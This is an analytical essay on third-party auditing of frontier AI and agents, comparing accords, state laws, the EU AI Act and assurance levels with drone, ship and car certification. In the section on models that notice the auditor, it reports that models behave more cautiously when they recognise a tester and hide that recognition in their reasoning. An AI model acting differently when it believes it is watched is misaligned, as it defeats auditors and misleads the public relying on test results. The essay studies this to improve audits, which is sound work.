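The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then.

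The deadline for hiring an auditor oddly falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which the auditor would presumably need as criteria. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write different ones. In the consortium that supplied the criteria for Waymo's audits, several competitors at least had to agree on a text.

Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. The auditors have no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. No one has to publish the results, either. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm in December, agreeing a narrow scope and showing the report only to its own directors.

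Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. Another auditor adds in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest in strict entry rules, which would keep out cheaper rivals and create demand for firms that already hold the required credentials.

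They are still right about the main problem, which is that with only six signatories, auditors will face the same pressure to please clients as emissions garages and rating agencies do. The most useful rules are therefore those on who pays auditors and who chooses them. Rules on qualifications need more care because the people who know most about testing AI models often work at small non-profit laboratories, not audit firms. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

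Independence from the developers may not be enough to win public trust either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties do not show that an evaluator's tests are wrong, but seals seem to work mainly on people who trust the issuer. An accurate auditor may therefore still fail to reassure people who regard it as partisan.

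### State laws and an industry body

An Illinois law requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). It had passed the legislature with broad support, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The law also has rules on access to the results, how long companies must keep them and what companies must publish, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill.

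The developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. This will let outsiders compare an auditor's findings with the company's public promises, which they cannot do under the accord.

California will keep a register of AI auditors and ban anyone not on it from offering AI audits, while working groups draw up standards for auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, so it could consider a bill in early 2027. A register helps people find auditors and lets the state remove them, but being listed is weak evidence of competence unless the state tests auditors first.

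Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating their own industry organisation to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and which can fine or expel them. A body with those powers could do more than publish best practices. Whether it would use them against one of its three largest members would depend a good deal on whether a government agency supervised it, as one does in finance.

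### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for these audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It recommends that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. A developer might test its public chatbot thoroughly, but auditors who examined only that chatbot would not notice if the developer's own staff used a stronger model with fewer safeguards, or if thieves copied the model from a badly protected server.

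The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditors take on trust. The costs are the researchers' loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model's answers and reasoning, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hides |
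| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Faults in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of computer hardware | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

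Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and that level 4 might not be ready until late 2027 even with prompt investment. Level 4's methods come partly from arms control, and the researchers envision uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

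The difference between the lower two levels is the most important one in practice. At level 1, auditors might report that they found no sign in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a developer that had reported only its best results. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, which would make it harder to cheat as Volkswagen did.

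By this standard, TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme resembled a level 2 audit in that it lasted months and included interviews, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the auditors repeated any tests.

The levels could mislead the public because they describe how thoroughly the auditors looked, not what they found. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a thorough audit can establish that safeguards are very poor. But a customer who sees "Assurance Level 3" in an advertisement will probably read it as a safety grade, much as buyers misread crash-test stars, so auditors should never publish the level without the finding.

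Another weakness is that the plan does not require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor until level 3, although it urges people to explore such arrangements sooner. Auditors at level 1 rely most on the company's word, so they have the most room to be lenient without getting caught. In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful under a package of reforms that included paying them from a central fund. Those reforms did not require advanced technology, so there seems to be no good reason to wait until level 3.

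Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out or benefit from such audits, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Their experience adds credibility to the lists of what each level would miss, but their employers' interest in audits is a reason for caution about the conclusion that the world needs many more of them.

### Access, and models that notice the auditor

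Developers and auditors disagree about what should count as access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify any agreed slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked two experienced critics about the idea.

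Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warns that auditors who have a desk in the office and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Both points are fair, but the access auditors need can also compromise their independence. Rotating auditors regularly would help, as long as each one leaves good notes for the next.

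Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details from the published findings, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects those decisions to be political and commercial. A neutral third party could make them, or the auditor could at least state how many passages the company cut and why.

AI models may behave more carefully when they recognise an inspector, which cars do only if someone has programmed them to. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be working for. The average effects were small, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. This behaviour is now harder to spot because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised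 the person, as older ones sometimes did.

Even a modest change of this kind can make an audit misleading. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of its ordinary tasks but only 0.2% when it takes the user for a tester. In 1,000 test tasks, it would make about two mistakes. From that result, an auditor would normally rule out an error rate above about 0.6%, and so would confidently reject the true rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind would increase the auditor's confidence without correcting the error.

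Chiodo proposes sampling the model's work when it does not seem to suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors need both staged tests, to look for dangers that have not yet occurred, and samples of real use, to check whether the tests were realistic. The samples would contain users' private conversations, so they would need the same kind of access rules as crash recordings.

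### Certificates for AI agents and management systems

A business that buys an AI agent has a narrower worry than a government does. For example, an online shop that wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds needs to know whether a stranger could persuade the agent to give an undeserved refund or reveal another customer's address.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up working on insurance for AI agents, now offer an assessment for such products. According to Desai, it combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, accountants check a company's controls over customer data, such as who can open the shop's order history. For AIUC-1, testers also test the agent itself, and repeat the tests every quarter.

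Quarterly retesting shortens the time a fault goes undetected but does not prevent faults. If an update introduced a fault at a random moment, customers would face it for an average of six and a half weeks before the next test, compared with 26 weeks under annual audits. Tests would miss a fault that appeared and disappeared between them. This may be acceptable for a refund agent, since the shop can cap refunds and recover some losses. An agent that controlled a hospital's drug orders would need a test before every significant change.

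AIUC's interest in insurance could make its certificates more reliable, because AIUC has a reason to keep its tests strict if it pays part of the losses that certified agents cause. That reason is much weaker if AIUC earns most of its money from selling certificates and policies while others pay the claims.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers the company that makes the agent, not the agent itself. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, and keep improving its controls. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including competence in AI. Together, the two standards could supply some of the auditor rules that the White House Accord lacks. But certification to ISO/IEC 42001 still assesses only processes, so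 the shop would learn that the agent's maker has a procedure for dealing with trickery but not how often the agent is tricked.

### Third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on self-certification for most "high-risk" uses of AI. For example, the maker of a system that ranks job applicants or marks exams checks it against the Act and declares that it conforms. An outside body must examine a biometric system, such as face recognition, if its maker has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices must also undergo outside examination where the law on those products already requires it.

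These duties were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed a postponement that moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including testing their models and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. A voluntary code for these developers calls for independent outside evaluators but makes exceptions, for example if a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

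A maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption is sensible for software that keeps learning, provided someone checks that the plan does not allow too much change. Without a substantial modification, a certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years, much longer than the three months between tests for AI agents.

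Cars, drones and ship equipment mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's direct requirements because they have their own approval laws. The EU is supposed to take the Act into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Passengers in driverless taxis are therefore protected mainly by vehicle approval rather than by the Act.

### Certifying outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argues that all of these schemes certify the wrong thing. It compares ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and finds that they are strong on process and risk but that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

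Under the proposal, independent certification would be tiered. Companies could reach the lowest tier mostly with evidence that responsible developers already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger proof of benefit in real use. The results would have to be comparable between companies and cover the whole deployed system.

The paper also explains why companies don't publish the evidence themselves. A developer that documents its product's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, and it avoids this by staying silent. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones then discount everyone's claims equally. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey cited in the paper, 73% of 56 venture capitalists expected firms that take responsible AI seriously to do better financially, but only 14% thought they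 were good at assessing the risks themselves.

The argument about process is convincing, and the driverless car supports it, since Waymo's crash record is more informative than its audits. But injuries are easy to count and almost everybody agrees that they are bad, while benefits are harder to measure and agree on. An AI tutor might improve test scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, a modest but useful gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need to randomly assign about 3,100 pupils to use the tutor or not, and wait most of a school year. By then the company might have replaced the underlying model twice, and the certificate would be accurate only for a product that no longer exists.

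People would also have to decide whether to count only higher scores as a benefit, or also the pupils' enjoyment or independence. Under the proposal, affected communities would help define benefit, which is fair but would make results harder to compare between companies.

A further problem is how it would combine results. It uses LEED as a model, a rating system in which a green building can make up for weak points with strong ones, and would let an AI system with good safety evidence enter the lowest tier before it has long-term evidence of benefit. That seems harmless, but evidence of benefit should not make up for poor safety. An AI tutor that raised scores while leaking children's messages should fail. Like a safety score for cars, the scheme needs minimum scores on individual criteria.

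The paper answers the objection that law would be more legitimate by pointing out that law is slow and certification can operate in the meantime. Its best evidence is SOC 2, which spread without a legal mandate because corporate buyers began to require it. Pressure from buyers could also work for AI agents, which are bought by companies with procurement departments. It would do much less for pupils or job applicants, who don't choose the system.

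### Drones

European drone rules begin by classifying the flight, rather than the drone, by risk. Drones in the lowest-risk category may not fly autonomously, so a company normally needs authorisation from its national aviation authority to have a drone carry blood samples across a town without a pilot able to intervene.

1. The company works out the risk on the ground from the drone's size and speed and from how many people live below the route.
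2. It works out the risk in the air from how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft.
3. The two risks together place the flight on a scale from I to VI.
4. The level determines the safety objectives and how strongly the company must prove that it meets each one. It may simply declare that it meets the least demanding ones, must supply evidence for others, and needs an outside body to confirm the most demanding.
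5. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) verifies the drone's design at level IV and must formally certify it at levels V and VI.

The company can lower the level by changing the flight. A route along a river puts fewer people at risk than one over a school, however good the drone is. This is a good way to reserve examiners' limited time for riskier flights, and robotaxi regulators could copy it by requiring less evidence for a slow shuttle on a private campus than for a taxi on a fast road.

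Drones also need fewer hours of operation than cars to produce useful statistics. To show that a type of drone loses control less than once in 10,000 flight hours, its maker needs about 30,000 hours without a loss of control. A hundred drones flying four hours a day would fly those hours in 75 days. If no more than one loss of control in 100 killed someone on the ground, the drone would kill fewer than one person per million flight hours. The one-in-100 figure comes from an estimate of how many people are below, so an examiner should check the population map as carefully as the flight log.

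The operator must keep maintenance records and information about its flights, including unusual events, for at least three years. It must keep staff training records for three years after a person leaves. These records are mostly logbooks, which help an authority find patterns across a fleet but may not include the detailed images and measurements that the UN rules require from a car after a collision. A significant change to the operation requires an updated authorisation.

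### Ships

Unlike the AI companies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is allowing years to gain experience before its rules become binding. It plans to have a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. Under the code, every ship still has a human master responsible for it, though the master need not be on board.

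A ship's owner describes what it will do and within what limits, such as crossing a particular fjord in waves up to a certain height. The owner then assesses what could go wrong and shows how the ship would reach a safe state if a sensor or the link to shore failed. The country where the ship is registered, its flag state, decides whether to accept the owner's case. Flag states delegate much of the examination to classification societies such as DNV and Lloyd's Register. These private bodies write technical rules for ships, approve the plans and inspect the finished vessel, usually every year, with a fuller survey every five years.

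A shipowner pays the classification society and can switch to a more lenient one, and can also register the ship in a more lenient country. Ports inspect foreign ships, and those in Europe and the North Atlantic publish how ships from each flag state and classification society have performed. Ships with a poorly performing flag state or society can expect more inspections, so owners who choose lenient examiners can lose time in port. Outsiders can also see which examiners' ships keep failing. Driverless cars have no equivalent system, but regulators could publish similar tables for the certifiers of robotaxis.

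Large ships must carry a voyage data recorder, which continuously stores the ship's position, speed and radar picture, and the voices on the bridge. Protected capsules keep at least the last 48 hours, and another copy on board keeps 30 days. The recorder is closer to Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box than to a car's recorder, which saves only a short period around a crash. A ship without a crew would have no conversation on the bridge to record. Investigators would instead need recordings of the conversations and screens in the control centre on shore, and of the delay on its link to the ship, just as they need records of a robotaxi's remote assistants.

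### What carries over from cars

Examiners of autonomous systems have almost the same incentives as examiners in other fields, so the same remedies should help, such as assigning examiners at random and having someone else repeat the tests. As in those fields, there is also a gap between following a process and performing well.

The statistics work less well for AI models, because nobody can list everything people will ask them to do. Suppose auditors send a model 100,000 requests and get no harmful answer. By the 3/n rule, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.003%, or 30,000 a day at a billion requests a day. That limit holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Few taxi passengers try to cause a crash, but some users of AI models deliberately search for requests that defeat the safeguards, so a low failure rate with ordinary users is little evidence of what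 a determined attacker could achieve.

AI models and agents also lack an agreed human baseline. Waymo's crashes can be compared with human drivers' because police forces have counted those for decades. Nobody has comparable records of how often office workers leak a file or give a customer bad advice. Researchers can build a baseline for a single task, perhaps by having experienced staff and an agent handle the same 1,000 refund requests. For a danger such as help with making a weapon, the useful comparison is between what the same person could do with and without the model. Either result is of little use for judging other tasks or dangers.

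Driverless cars get new software every few weeks, but they still drive on the same roads. An AI developer can replace the whole model, and a customer can change its instructions or connect it to a bank account without asking the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days, and they want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

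AI auditors have one advantage over car companies, which must test on a track or in a simulator that may not match the road. They can copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times on the same case, at little cost and without endangering anyone.

Operating limits are probably the most useful idea that certifiers of AI agents could borrow from cars. A robotaxi's approval limits where and in what weather it can drive. A certifier could likewise approve an agent to issue refunds of up to £100, using a named model and without access to other customers' records, and withdraw the approval if any of those conditions changed. A shop using the agent could act on that decision, and a tester could check it in a few days.
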